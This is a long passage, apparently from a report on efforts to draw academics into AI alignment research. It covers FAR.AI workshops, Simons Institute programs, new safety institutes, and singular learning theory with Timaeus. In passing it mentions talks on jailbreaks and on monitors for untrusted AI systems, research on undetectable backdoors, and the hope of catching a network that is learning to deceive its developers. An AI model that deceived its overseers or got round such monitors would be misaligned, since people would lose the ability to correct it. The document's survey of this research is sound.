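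*London Alignment Workshop 2026* lists 19 lightning talks, the same number as in San Francisco. People at universities or academic research institutes gave six of them, compared with 13 in 2023. Five came from Google DeepMind. Several of the six academics already worked on safety, including Usman Anwar of Cambridge, the lead author of the 2024 research agenda. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning professor at New York University, appears to be one of the few outsiders. He presented a new measure of information that predicts how well models cope with unfamiliar data.

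Some researchers have taken part in several of the workshops. Stephen Casper, who was a doctoral student at MIT for most of this time, has spoken at all seven of FAR.AI's workshops. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, has spoken at or moderated sessions in five. Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois, gave a five-minute lightning talk in Santa Cruz in October 2024 and spoke again in Singapore and San Diego. Within 17 months of his first talk, he was choosing speakers as a member of the programme committee for London. He was already studying how people could misuse AI agents when he gave that first talk, so he may not have needed persuading.

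Repeat visits probably strengthen working relationships, but they leave fewer places for newcomers. This is a smaller problem at a workshop of 300 people than at one of 80. In his opening remarks in San Diego, *AI in 2025* (2025), Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, addressed both people new to the community and those who had been there from the start.

FAR.AI's descriptions of its workshops have also changed. In 2023 it said they were mainly for machine learning researchers who wanted to learn about safety. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes "AI safety practitioners" trying to make their field more like engineering, in a programme that also covered national regulation. The change had begun by February 2024, when Tan described the New Orleans guests as researchers "working to align" advanced AI. Two months earlier, FAR.AI had presented the same meeting as a chance for machine learning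 researchers to learn about the subject.

The application form may be partly responsible. Someone with several safety projects can easily describe their experience and interest in alignment, while a distinguished statistician who is vaguely curious will look weaker. Because the field has grown so much, there are also far more qualified insiders competing for each place.

Some of the shift towards an insider audience may be a sign of success, since a professor who came as an outsider in 2023 may return as an alignment researcher in 2026. Kolter and Conitzer would both look like insiders today. Without knowing who the other guests were, nobody can tell how much of the shift came from outsiders joining the field and how much from organisers inviting people they already know.

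FAR.AI now also reaches outsiders through smaller events on single subjects. In May 2026, it and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on secure and verifiable AI alongside a major computer security conference in San Francisco. They invited specialists in cryptography, hardware and computer security to start "concrete collaborations". Alignment needs these specialists' skills. The workshop looks like a better introduction than the main series for academics outside machine learning, because the organisers went to the specialists' own conference rather than expecting them to attend a machine learning one. FAR.AI's *Events* page lists two upcoming meetings, both policy conferences in 2027, but no Alignment Workshop.

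### A conference that ended in a document

On 26 April 2025, three days after the Singapore workshop, more than 100 people from 11 countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 May, presents the result.

Twelve days is very fast for a document with so many contributors. The organisers managed it because a committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had written a draft beforehand. They based it on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, and on existing research agendas, including the one by Anwar and colleagues. They sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the conference.

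The final text divides the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. It leaves out policy research. Because researchers use the same terms in different ways, it defines the ones it uses, without claiming that its definitions are better than others. It also identifies work that rivals would gain from sharing, and compares this with Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several Chinese institutions and a number of governments, all in a personal capacity.

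The Alignment Workshops have produced no joint statement like the Singapore document. A joint statement gives organisers something to show for their money, and governments can use it even if the participants have no further contact. FLI's 2015 open letter had much of its influence this way, through a donor and a funding agency. The Singapore document doesn't show that anyone started working together, because commenting on a draft takes an afternoon and a list of more than 100 names can't show who wrote what.

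The conference also did little to bring in new people. At least nine of the contributors, including Bengio, Casper and Kolter, had spoken at the workshop three days earlier, and many of the rest came from safety organisations or government institutes. Some may have formed collaborations abroad, especially between China and the West, whose researchers have fewer chances to meet, but Song and colleagues don't report any.

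Two other meetings FAR.AI helped run also led to joint texts. The first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in 2023, brought together prominent scientists from several countries and produced a statement with technical and policy recommendations. A workshop in Berkeley in April 2024 led to a position paper on "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches aimed at quantitative safety guarantees. FAR.AI says the scientists it invited to Berkeley had already converged on these approaches independently, which presumably made the paper much easier to write. Newcomers at an Alignment Workshop may still be deciding whether the problem is real, so they have much less to agree on after two days.

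## Semester programs at a theory institute: the Simons Institute

At a two-day workshop, newcomers can hear about alignment and meet a few people who work on it, but they don't have time to try a problem together. Theory institutes offer much longer stays. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation and brings theoretical computer scientists together for a semester at a time. Between August 2023 and April 2025, it ran a workshop on language models, a year-long program on the same subject and, near the end of that program, a week on keeping superintelligent models safe.

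### How a program runs

A small committee of specialists organises each program. The spring 2021 program on the theoretical foundations of computer systems had five organisers, from universities in Houston, Vienna, Paris, Oxford and New Haven. Long-term visitors move to Berkeley and work in one building, Calvin Lab. Some are senior academics, and others hold research fellowships. The Simons Institute reserves these fellowships for "exceptional scientists" who join at least one semester-long program (*Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Summer 2025*, 2024).

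The boot camp that opened the 2021 program consisted of five days of tutorials, according to SAT Live's *Simons institute Theoretical Foundations of Computer Systems Boot Camp* (2021). The first tutorial lasted two hours, far longer than a conference talk, so the speaker had time to start with the basics. The pandemic forced the boot camp online, so participants heard the lectures without gathering at the institute.

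Several week-long workshops follow, each on a narrower theme, with speakers and guests who may stay only for that week. Participants have few fixed commitments in the long stretches between workshops. In spring 2025, for example, the language-model program had seven full weeks between its first and second workshops. The format depends on these weeks, because they give a complexity theorist time to spend several afternoons at a whiteboard with someone they met at a tutorial. The Institute films the talks, but this informal work leaves almost no public record.

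Visitors have to apply early. The deadline for summer 2025 fellowships was 31 August 2024, and the Simons Institute (2025) was inviting applications for autumn 2026 in early October 2025. This lead time suits professors arranging a sabbatical but is slow for a field like AI. The Institute held a one-week workshop on language models within nine months of ChatGPT's release, but its year-long program began about a year after the workshop.

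### From a workshop to a special year

The August 2023 workshop was mainly about what language models can do and why they work. According to the schedule on the blog Nuit Blanche (2023), the first day opened with a talk by Yin Tat Lee of Microsoft Research on "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Christiano, Carlini and Steinhardt, who had all worked on safety, gave talks during the week, as did Adam Kalai, a computer scientist who later worked on safety at OpenAI. Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer who had become the Institute's director in 2018, moderated a panel.

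The special year ran through the 2024–25 academic year. Its first part began with a boot camp, where the Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli gave a 93-minute lecture, according to *Large Language Models and Transformers*, an entry in Class Central's catalogue of online courses. IVADO, an AI research centre in Montreal, joined as a partner for the second part, from January to May 2025. IVADO (2024) said the partnership would bring eight to ten researchers and students from Canadian universities to Berkeley as long-term visitors.

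Eight people organised the spring program. Two of them, Goldwasser and Yoshua Bengio, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The others included Barak; Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley theorist best known for quantum computing; Siva Reddy of McGill University in Montreal, who studies language models; and Surbhi Goel, a learning theorist who had once held a Simons-Berkeley fellowship.

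### How much of the year concerned alignment

The program's stated goal was to understand the revolution in language models "through a wide lens". IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* begins with what the models mean for theories of grammar, the brain and human intelligence. It then turns to concrete questions about computation, such as how to make training time grow nearly in proportion to the length of the input, and after these to alignment, trust, security, interpretability, fairness and law. IVADO expected alignment, trust and security to play "a central role" in the models' effect on society, and defined alignment as the gap between complex human values and the mechanisms behind AI decisions. That definition centres on human values, the part of the problem that theorists find hardest to state mathematically.

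The events give a better idea of the balance.

| Event | Date | Place of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boot camp, part 1 | Autumn 2024 | A general introduction to language models |
| Event covering alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright | Autumn 2024 | One of four topics |
| Language models, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience | 3–7 February 2025 | Not a theme |
| The future of language models and transformers | 31 March–4 April 2025 | Not a theme |
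| Safety-Guaranteed LLMs | 14–18 April 2025 | The whole workshop |

There is little public record of the autumn event. Class Central's *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* lists a 24-minute lecture by Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, on all four topics. The two earlier spring workshops covered other subjects. IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience* describes a workshop on how language models' behaviour and internal workings compare with those of people processing language. IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* describes an exploratory meeting on new architectures and ways of training with less data.

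Alignment took up five of the spring's 15 workshop days, or one week in a semester of about twenty. Residents could have spent the other weeks on alignment or on other topics, such as scaling laws or linguistics. The safety workshop was the last of the three, so anyone it persuaded to work on alignment had at most six weeks left in Berkeley to start, compared with more than three months if it had been held in February.

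### A week on safety

Bengio, Reddy, Vazirani and Sasha Rush of Cornell organised the workshop Safety-Guaranteed LLMs. They described it as "futuristic" in flavour and said it was about the safety of superintelligent models. They could risk this framing because of their reputations and because the rest of the program had already drawn people to Berkeley to think about language models.

The workshop description proposed comparing two views of safety, one based on reinforcement learning and the other Bayesian. Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that the designers didn't want, and Michael Cohen of Berkeley spoke on the risk that advanced agents of this kind could cause human extinction. In the Bayesian view, a system assigns probabilities to competing explanations of the world and updates them with evidence. In principle, it could then avoid any action that a reasonably likely explanation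 implied was dangerous. Bengio, who favours this approach, gave the week's special lecture, part of a series named after Richard Karp, the Institute's founding director. Mathematicians with no connection to AI also lecture in the series, so including Bengio presented AI safety as a normal subject for theorists.

IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 hour-long talks over the five days. Some speakers discussed safeguards that operate after training. Barak proposed using more computing power when a model answers, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic described monitors for AI systems that their developers don't trust. Others discussed jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Judging by their titles and speakers, about six talks were mainly about mathematical theory or guarantees. Irving and Piliouras spoke on debate, Goldwasser asked what researchers can learn about AI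 safety from the theory of cryptography, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center discussed estimating a model's probability of failure from its internal workings.

Only about a quarter of the safety week at the theory institute was theory. Most of the speakers were machine learning researchers, and much of the programme would have suited one of FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, though each speaker had an hour rather than a lightning talk's five minutes. An hour is long enough to state a problem exactly and show where the proof gets stuck, which a visiting theorist needs. But the talks took up most of each day. There were 23 hours of talks and four and a half hours of coffee breaks, and participants arranged their own lunch. The agenda had one panel and one reception but no small-group sessions. The February workshop had been looser, with long breaks and open discussions, according to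 IVADO's *AI Meets Neuroscience* (2025).

At least 13 of the 23 speakers already worked on alignment or AI safety. All seven speakers from outside universities worked on safety, at organisations including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Among the academics, Barak, Grosse and Kolter had spoken at the first Alignment Workshop in 2023, Piliouras had co-written a paper on debate, and Bengio and Steinhardt were well known for their views on AI risk.

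Some of the others brought a method from their own speciality, as organisers hope. Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal studies causation, and argued that her field's way of learning causal variables from data was well suited to interpretability. Her colleague Aaron Courville, a leading figure in deep learning, treated negotiations between language models as social dilemmas, in which each party gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is. The agenda doesn't show whether either of them was new to alignment.

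### Who could attend

The Institute held open registration for the workshop, seated people first come, first served, and opened an overflow room with a live stream when the auditorium filled up. It promised recordings within about two weeks. Unlike the Alignment Workshops' invitations, open registration admits people the organisers don't know, such as a curious mathematics graduate student, but it can also admit protesters. According to IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), members of the public interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to all AI development. IVADO didn't identify the protesters or the talk, but took the interruption as a sign of rising public anxiety.

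IVADO sponsored 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend. It offered travel grants of C$3,000 (a little over US$2,000) per workshop, so the delegation would have cost at most C$96,000 if each member received one. Applicants needed a post or a place at a Canadian university and had to be actively researching language models or a related field. IVADO favoured doctoral students, postdocs and other early-career researchers. These rules suited a Canadian funder that wanted to strengthen its own researchers, but they did little to bring in complexity theorists or cryptographers. Applicants with a track record in language models were also likely to know about safety already.

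If ten long-term visitors stayed for the whole semester, they spent about 200 person-weeks in Berkeley, compared with 32 for the delegation. Yet IVADO doesn't name any of them or describe their work in its account of the workshop. It reports that participants praised the openness of the discussions and that talks such as Goldwasser's and Irving's helped inspire them to connect cryptography with AI safety. It gives no example of such a connection, but it published the account 24 days after the last talk, when there had hardly been time for one.

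### What followed in Berkeley and Montreal

Several people returned to the Institute's language-model events over the two years. Choi spoke in August 2023 and then helped organise the spring program. Ganguli lectured at the boot camp and co-organised the February workshop. Song gave a 24-minute talk in the autumn and an hour-long talk in April on future directions in AI safety research. This is good evidence that the Institute built a group around language models, but weaker evidence that it did the same for alignment, because the people who returned to talk about safety, such as Song and Steinhardt, had already been working on it.

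Two of the organisers are the clearest cases of theorists moving towards safety. Barak was working for both OpenAI and Harvard by April 2025, but he had spoken at the San Francisco workshop two years earlier, so the program can't have introduced him to the subject. Goldwasser had also published on undetectable backdoors in 2022, before the Institute held any of these events. She then moderated the panel, helped organise the year and spoke on cryptography and safety. She has since co-founded an institute for safe superintelligence. If months of exposure change what people work on, one would expect the hosts to change first, because they are there every semester.

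Vazirani's commitment to alignment is harder to judge. He co-organised the safety workshop but did not give a talk, and his biography for the program lists learning theory, algorithms, complexity and quantum computing as his interests, but not alignment. Helping to run the week-long workshop suggests some commitment, though senior staff at an institute also lend their names to programs far from their own research.

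The Institute returned to other subjects. Its summer 2025 program was on cryptography, and the two it announced for autumn 2026 are on spectral theory and pseudorandomness, areas of mathematics with no direct link to alignment. The Institute rotates subjects by design because it serves its whole field. But different people now work in the building where visitors could easily collaborate, and a visitor who left Berkeley in May 2025 with a half-finished alignment proof has no program on the subject to return to there in autumn 2026.

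The work continued longer in Montreal, where IVADO ran its own semester at the Université de Montréal from August to December 2025. Its subject was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. IVADO (2025) planned it like a Simons program, with a four-day boot camp in August, a workshop on the agents' capabilities and safety in October, and another on their real-world use in November. Reddy, a co-organiser in Berkeley, was a leading figure in the Montreal semester, and Bengio spoke at the first workshop.

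IVADO announced the semester on 1 April 2025, two weeks before the safety workshop, so the workshop probably did not prompt it, although IVADO said in May that the semester built on the workshop's momentum. IVADO may well have learned how to run such a program from its wider partnership with the Simons Institute, since the spring in Berkeley had been IVADO's first thematic semester.

The subject was different in Montreal, where IVADO wanted researchers in language, computer vision, robotics and ethics, and didn't mention theoretical computer science. IVADO's *Assessing and Improving the Capabilities and Safety of Agents* includes one talk on using agents for office work, another on using them for causal reasoning in science, and Bengio's on "Scientist AI", his proposal for a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon applied control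 theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft stable, to what an agent should do after it detects danger, when most safeguards simply refuse to continue.

*Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop* (Tur, 2025), a report by an undergraduate at McGill, begins with the surge of excitement about what agents can do, and the first talk it describes is about building them. A student who spent the autumn at these events would have learned a good deal about safety and at least as much about making agents more capable. Any broad program runs this risk, because alignment competes for attention with problems that are easier to publish on and that companies will pay people to solve.

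Reddy told participants at the November workshop that conferences are good for visibility but that collaboration comes more naturally in the close-knit setting of a workshop, according to IVADO's *When AI Becomes Agentic* (2026). The comparison between Scialog and the huge March Meetings supports his view, but it doesn't show whether a semester program, which costs more, improves on a workshop.

### What months of contact could add

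The Harvard, hurricane and Scialog studies all concern meetings that lasted a few days at most. The simplest version of the model that Zajdela and colleagues fitted to Scialog nevertheless gives a reason to expect more from a residency. Suppose two visitors keep up a steady level of contact, x, measured as a share of the maximum. P, the probability that they will collaborate, stops changing when strengthening (at speed S) and weakening (at speed W) balance:

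S × x × (1 − P) = W × P × (1 − x)

Solving for P gives

P = Sx / (Sx + W(1 − x))

If strengthening and weakening happen at the same speed (S = W), this reduces to P = x. Two people who keep up a fifth of the maximum contact would settle at a 20% chance of collaborating.

Contact still drops when the residents fly home, as it does after a two-day workshop. If the better-fitting version with a threshold is right, a semester gives people many more chances to pass that threshold. The study of grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health also suggests that repeated contact matters. But nobody knows whether constants fitted to a few days would apply over four months.

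Long stays also suit the work because a theorist may need weeks to discover that an attractive definition leaves out the part that matters. In Berkeley, they could test the definition with a colleague there who trains language models, then return with a better one the following week. A semester would also give cross-disciplinary pairs the extra time that Lane and colleagues' results suggest they need.

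The other advantages come from the host. In April 2025, academics, companies, charities and a British government body all spoke on a university campus, so no participant had to visit a rival's office or accept an invitation from an advocacy group. Theoretical computer scientists already know the Simons Institute and want to go there. Goldwasser shared a Gödel Prize, the leading award for papers in that field, for work on interactive proofs, which provide much of the theory behind debate. An assistant professor can tell their department they are spending a semester at her institute without having to explain or defend alignment.

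### Why visitors may keep their old problems

That same freedom lets people ignore alignment. A fellow who comes for a program on language models can spend the semester proving theorems about how transformers compute, and the Institute would consider that a success. Many visitors will also arrive with unfinished papers. Early-career fellows have an especially strong reason to finish theirs, because they will soon be looking for jobs and committees from their home field will judge them.

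Programs also attract people who are already interested in their subject. A theorist who applies nine months ahead for a year on language models already finds AI interesting, and one who registers for a workshop on superintelligence has probably thought about the risks. Some of them might have published on alignment anyway, so counting their later papers would make the program look more effective than it was. An institute could reduce this problem by comparing the later publications of accepted fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, since it has both lists. A program with a handful of fellows would have to pool several years to detect anything but a large effect.

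A careful search for papers that thank the Institute for hosting their authors could find some results of its programs. But authors normally thank a host for the office and the visit whether or not the idea began there, so an acknowledgement alone would not show that a program led to the work.

Aaronson's move into alignment shows that it can take much more than a semester. After two years at OpenAI, he received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. His five years of support are about ten times as long as a Simons visitor's, and the grant also pays for students. At OpenAI he also had a job to do, and colleagues could tell him if a problem was irrelevant. Visitors to a theory institute don't report to anyone, which is why many theorists go.

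### Institutes that stay on one subject

Two new organisations have adopted parts of the theory-institute model but not the rotation. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that Goldwasser founded with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. (A different Kalai co-wrote *How to Avoid Debate*.) People once designed encryption by trial and error, patching each scheme after someone broke it, until cryptographers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. The founders want to do the same for AI safety. RESI plans a visitor program and working groups on subjects such as verification, incentives and law.

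RESI's founders had ties to one another before the Simons workshop of August 2023, in which Goldwasser and Kalai both took part. Vaikuntanathan, for example, wrote his doctorate under Goldwasser at MIT. RESI doesn't mention the Simons Institute in explaining its origins, and the three could have started it without any language-model program, though the program probably gave Goldwasser a clearer view of what alignment researchers needed.

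The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in the San Francisco Bay Area, plans to start its first full research semester in January 2027. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced it that September. Tsimerman had first announced that he would join OpenAI, but then founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Jackson in the Süddeutsche Zeitung interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and Coefficient Giving has provided the first $10 million. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI will run seminars, working groups and guest lectures like a university mathematics department, and Tsimerman wants to bring newcomers up to speed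 on existing theories quickly, as a boot camp does.

Tsimerman, a leading mathematician who has changed fields, is the kind of recruit alignment organisers have wanted since MIRI's first workshops. He had watched AI with growing concern for about a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could kill nearly everyone. As with Aaronson, the concern came years before the move, and the published accounts don't credit a workshop or semester program with prompting the concern or the move.

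A permanent institute lets theorists finish proofs they couldn't complete in a semester, because the people and the subject will still be there the following year. But a cryptographer can spend a semester at the Simons Institute without declaring a position on superintelligence, while someone who accepts a post at MAISI or RESI has more or less declared one. So permanent institutes will probably be better at keeping theorists than at attracting undecided ones.

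MAISI and RESI differ on how to treat the careers of the people they attract. Tsimerman says that MAISI isn't interested in credit, and it will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long. This is easy for a Fields medallist to accept, but it could hurt the career of a postdoc who hopes to return to a mathematics department. RESI also puts sharing ideas ahead of being first to publish, but it promises to protect junior researchers' credit and support their careers. That promise may matter more than the length of the stay to a young theorist deciding whether to spend a year on alignment.

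## Meetings built around one theory: singular learning theory

Visitors to the Simons Institute could spend a semester on almost any question about language models, but other organisers have built meetings around one body of mathematics, so that everybody learns the same tools and then works on related problems. A well-documented example is singular learning theory (SLT), which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over about 20 years. In June 2023, a group of mathematicians and alignment researchers held a summit on SLT in Berkeley. Three of them later helped found Resolution, an alignment organisation that received a $160 million grant in 2026.

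### The mathematics on offer

Standard statistical theory assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different model. This is true of a straight line fitted to data, because changing the slope or the height changes the predictions. It is not true of neural networks, where doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Mathematicians call models with this kind of redundancy singular.

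In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan interviewed the mathematician who did most to connect the theory with alignment. Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, finds the redundancy from doubling some weights and halving others boring, because it occurs everywhere in a network. He is interested in redundancy that varies between solutions. A network can model the same data in several ways, some of which leave more freedom to change the weights than others.

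The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all the parameter settings and moves it towards the ones that fit the data. Its central result concerns the free energy F, a measure of how badly the model as a whole predicts n data points. Lower is better. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives the formula for large n, which in simpler notation is

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

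L is the loss per data point at the best parameter setting, and the logarithms are natural. The other two terms penalize complexity; in them, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. The formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n.

In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n. In a singular model, λ can be smaller than d/2, as Liam Carroll explains in *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet gives the simplest case, a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Two parameters can vary without changing the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

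Let K measure how far a model with two parameters, w1 and w2, is from the truth, so that K is zero for a perfect setting. If K = w1² + w2², the model is ordinary, and K is zero only when both parameters are zero. If K = w1²w2², K is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross, and the singularity is the point where its two lines meet.

Nearly perfect settings are far more common around the cross. Suppose both parameters lie between −1 and 1. Settings with K below 1/10,000 make up 5.6% of the singular model's square but only 0.008% of the ordinary model's, where they form a tiny disc in the middle. The learning coefficient describes how quickly a model's share shrinks as the threshold for K is lowered.

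To find λ exactly, mathematicians change coordinates until K is a product of powers, a step they call resolving the singularity. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that this is always possible. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the rule for then computing λ. For each coordinate, let k be its power in K and h its power in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches areas. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k.

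The singular example is already a product, so h is 0 and k is 2 for both coordinates, and λ = 1/2. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that tie for the smallest value of (h + 1)/k, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) sets out, so m = 2. In the ordinary example, substituting w1 = u and w2 = uv turns K into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only u affects λ. The substitution scales areas by a factor of u, so h is 1 for u and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2 as expected.

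With 10,000 data points, log n is 9.21 and log log n is 2.22. The ordinary model has a penalty of 9.21, while the singular model, which also has two parameters, has a penalty of ½ × 9.21 − 2.22 = 2.39. If both models fitted the data equally well and were equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian would now consider the singular model about 900 times as probable, though the terms the formula leaves out could change this figure.

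This attracted algebraic geometers, who had long studied a closely related number for complex spaces. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, the literature on the real version, which learning theory needs, remains sparse. Murfet recalls that finding λ for a single model could take one doctoral student and some hard algebraic geometry. λ has an exact value that other mathematicians can check, and journals in the visitor's own field would publish the result. It is much less clear whether knowing λ helps to align AI systems.

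### Why a network might learn in stages

The argument for relevance starts by applying the same trade-off to different regions of one model's parameter space. Suppose one region contains a crude solution and another contains an accurate one, whose loss is 0.01 lower per data point but whose λ is 5 higher. The accurate solution's advantage in fit grows as 0.01n, while its extra penalty grows as 5 log n, so it overtakes the crude solution at about 4,200 data points.

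The change is abrupt. With 3,000 data points, the learner assigns the crude region more than 20,000 times the probability of the accurate one. With 5,000, it assigns the accurate region more than 1,600 times the probability of the crude one. Researchers call such a jump a phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes in physics such as freezing.

If real networks learn this way, their abilities could arrive in steps that researchers can detect by tracking λ. Researchers could then examine each new ability as it appears, without having to analyze the finished network, and perhaps stop training if the network had begun to learn something dangerous, such as deceiving its developers.

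But the mathematics describes a Bayesian learner that sees more and more data, while companies train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting to reduce the loss. Murfet told Filan that applying the Bayesian results to SGD is not theoretically justified. He treats doing so as a source of predictions to test.

### The summit in Berkeley and the conference in Oxford

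The first summit ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. Lin (2023) announced it in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, a post on the blog of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley. Registration was free, and Lin invited readers to join any of the events. The first week had live-streamed tutorials from the institute, meant to be accessible to anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. The second week had in-person research talks, with time for discussion and collaboration.

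This resembles a theory institute's boot camp and research program, shortened to two weeks. The tutorials were online, so people could sample the theory without travelling. Filan, who worked on AI safety and hosted a podcast about it, took a week off to listen, asked what he calls basic questions, and skipped the second week. The organisers recorded over 20 hours of lectures and later recommended them as preparation for other events.

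Shaowei Lin, who announced the summit, had shown in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) how to get λ directly from the functions that define a model. Watanabe gave the keynote. Most people who knew the theory well were in Japan, and Murfet describes the community as very small when he joined it. The summit therefore had to teach the theory to alignment researchers as well as alignment to mathematicians.

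A four-day workshop in Amsterdam followed in September, then a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a week-long conference at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, from 5 to 12 November. In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) offered free attendance, food and lodging but didn't promise to pay for travel. They recommended Carroll's introduction and the summit lectures as preparation. The conference filled up.

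Their advertisement stated openly that superintelligent AI poses a serious risk to humanity and that this was the reason for the research. It also invited people who doubted the argument to come and contribute "on their own terms". They could do so because the value of λ doesn't depend on anyone's views about extinction.

Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of these meetings, says academics came to Oxford from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. A further two-day program introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems. This program is the part of the series closest to what MIRI had wanted ten years earlier, but Timaeus doesn't name the researchers or report what they did with the problems.

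At a meeting in Wytham, almost certainly this conference, Murfet and his student Will Troiani talked with specialists in linear logic and began to wonder how a Bayesian learner would choose between computer programs that produce the same data. Some alignment researchers had reasoned as if training favours the shortest description of the data, and had drawn worrying conclusions about what training might produce. In a LessWrong post, Murfet argues that if programs sometimes make errors as they run, the learner will also favour ones that still work after a mistake, even if they are longer. He stresses that this setting is far from real neural networks, but the post corrected an assumption that other people were relying on, and it came from a conversation between people who would not normally attend the same event.

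### From an agenda to an organisation

In July 2023, to mark the end of the summit, its organisers published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which compares the training of a network to the growth of an embryo. Biologists learn about an adult animal by following the stages of its development, and the organisers intended to explain a network similarly, by finding and examining its phase transitions one at a time. They planned to spend the first six months checking whether known examples behaved as the theory predicts.

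The agenda also listed ways it might fail. Only a small fraction of a network's important structures might form in phase transitions, or transitions might happen so often that nobody could tell which ones mattered. Each transition might involve most of the network, leaving researchers no better off than if they had studied the whole network. Or transitions might produce separate structures that never add up to an understanding of the system. A visitor could work on any of these possibilities and get a publishable result, even a discouraging one.

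Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who had both studied theoretical physics, launched Timaeus in October 2023 with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later an organiser of ILIAD. It started with a $142,000 grant from donors led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others. Murfet set the research agenda but stayed in Melbourne. One of Timaeus's stated purposes was to bring established scientists into alignment through concrete projects. It admitted that this could also speed up AI development, but argued that scientists would take an interest anyway, and that what mattered was when they started contributing and what they worked on.

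The team first needed a practical way to measure λ. Murfet had been very pessimistic about this because the exact value depends on the learner's probabilities over all parameter settings near a solution, which nobody can compute for a large network. His colleague Susan Wei and his doctoral student Edmund Lau tried an approximation that takes little compute and samples nearby settings by adding noise to gradient steps. λ is low if the loss barely rises when the parameters move.

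*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applied this method to several kinds of network, including deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Deep linear networks multiply matrices together, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived their true learning coefficients, so the researchers could check the estimates, which were accurate. Nobody knows the true values for language models, and Murfet trusts the changes in the estimates more than the numbers themselves.

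Researchers then used the method to find stages in the training of a small language model with about three million parameters. Murfet counts four or five, mostly invisible in the training loss curve. In later work, the researchers measured λ for individual attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to draw on, while freezing all the other weights. In Filan's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, recorded at FAR.AI's workshop in Santa Cruz, Hoogland says this helped them find a circuit that matches nested brackets and quotation marks.

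A paper by Carroll and colleagues comes closest to showing the theory's central trade-off, and its results follow the pattern the formula predicts. They trained transformers on linear regression problems. With an intermediate number of problems, the networks first learned a general rule and later switched to memorising the training problems. The memorised solution fitted the training set better but had a higher λ, which rose with the number of problems until the solution was too complex for the networks to learn.

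By February 2025, Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It said it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters, and one of its papers had earned a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Later papers cover how the influence of a training example changes between stages of training, and how far a network can be compressed. According to Timaeus' *Latest News*, Elliott and colleagues added a paper on reinforcement learning in January 2026.

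This is a strong record for an organisation that began with three core members and a small grant. But Timaeus notes that the researchers had mostly or entirely finished two of the early papers before it launched, so not all of the early results can be credited to the organisation, let alone to the summit.

### Objections and replies

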